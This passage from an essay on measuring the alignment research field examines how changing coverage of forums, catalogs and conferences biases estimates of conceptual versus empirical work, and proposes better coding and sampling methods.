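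Each submission must also be available as a preprint on arXiv or a similar site, except for types of paper the site doesn't accept. If theorists write journal papers about ideas they would once have posted on a forum, the number of conceptual papers on arXiv will rise without an increase in conceptual research. If they publish both a forum post and a paper, anyone combining forum and arXiv data may count the same idea twice.

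The journal may leave out speculative philosophy. A reader of the first announcement asked whether it would take philosophy that even its author considered unsettled. The organizers answered that publishing in fields with less objective standards would be risky for a new technical journal. The journal is therefore likely to make mathematical theory more visible than other conceptual work.

### Was the bias constant?

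People who use these records can reply that a constant bias still leaves trends readable. By the formula, if a/b stays the same, the measured odds change by the same factor as the true odds. Suppose the forum in the invented example had always recorded 90% of conceptual work and 30% of empirical work. The measured share of conceptual work would have fallen from 67% to 43% as the true share fell from 40% to 20%. The records would have shown the right direction but overstated the fall by about 4 percentage points.

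The reply fails for most of the records because their coverage did change:

| Change in coverage | Likely effect on the measured conceptual share |
|---|---|
| MIRI kept its research private by default from late 2018 | Lower |
| The Alignment Forum took submissions from non-members from 2021 | Unclear |
| Companies kept more of their findings internal | Higher |
| The 2025 catalog's compilers searched arXiv more widely | Lower |
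| arXiv restricted position papers | Lower in counts of papers, perhaps higher on forums |
| The Alignment Journal began taking submissions in 2026 | Higher in counts of papers, perhaps lower on forums |

These changes push the answer in both directions, but they happened at different times and affected different records, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. It is more useful to estimate how much coverage would have to change to produce the whole measured trend.

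The 2024 catalog listed about one theory output for every seven others, and the 2025 catalog listed one for every eleven. If coverage of other work improved by half relative to coverage of theory, that would be enough to explain the difference. An improvement of that size is quite plausible because the 2025 search was much wider.

Changes in coverage can't easily explain the trend in conference papers. In Silva and Oduro's data, agent foundations made up 6 of 34 safety papers in 2020 and about 8 of 1,282 in 2025. To produce that fall in share with no change in the underlying research, conferences would have had to become about 34 times less likely to publish agent foundations papers relative to other safety papers. Even if two of the six early papers belonged under another topic, the factor would be about 21. A change that large is hard to believe, though conferences may well have become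 more open to experimental safety research.

### How to get a better count

The first step is to write down the categories before looking at the data. The rules should cover how to classify proofs about neural networks, small demonstrations of a theoretical worry, and essays about evaluations. They should also include separate categories for mixed work and for posts that aren't research. Otherwise coders can adjust the boundaries as they go, perhaps without noticing, until the results match what they expected.

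Coders should then apply the same rules to old and new posts together, in random order and with dates and authors removed. This would keep differences between coders from looking like a trend, though it won't hide a post's age completely, since a mention of a particular model often reveals it.

The sample also has to be large enough to show a change. If 10% of 200 posts sampled from a year are conceptual, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Reliably detecting a fall from 12% to 8% would take nearly 900 posts from each year.

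Even with two independent coders, simple agreement can be misleading when one category is rare, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each call 10 out of 100 posts conceptual. They agree on 90 of the 100 posts but have only five conceptual posts in common. They would agree on about 82 posts by chance alone, so kappa is only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

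A sample from outside the community would help estimate a and b themselves. Someone could choose researchers from university departments, companies and several countries, collect their publications, and check how many of each kind the catalog includes. Suppose it included 60 of 100 conceptual pieces and 40 of 100 empirical ones. Theory's measured share of 8.4% would then correspond to a true share of about 5.8%. Researchers could also report how many unpublished projects of each type they had finished, without revealing their contents.

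Anyone reporting a share should also report the number of pieces behind it. In the invented forum example, the measured share of conceptual work fell only slightly, but the number of recorded conceptual pieces halved, from 360 to 180. In the catalog example, the share fell by more than half, but the number fell only from 180 to 150. Coverage of conceptual work stayed the same in both examples, so the counts fell in proportion to the actual amount of conceptual work.
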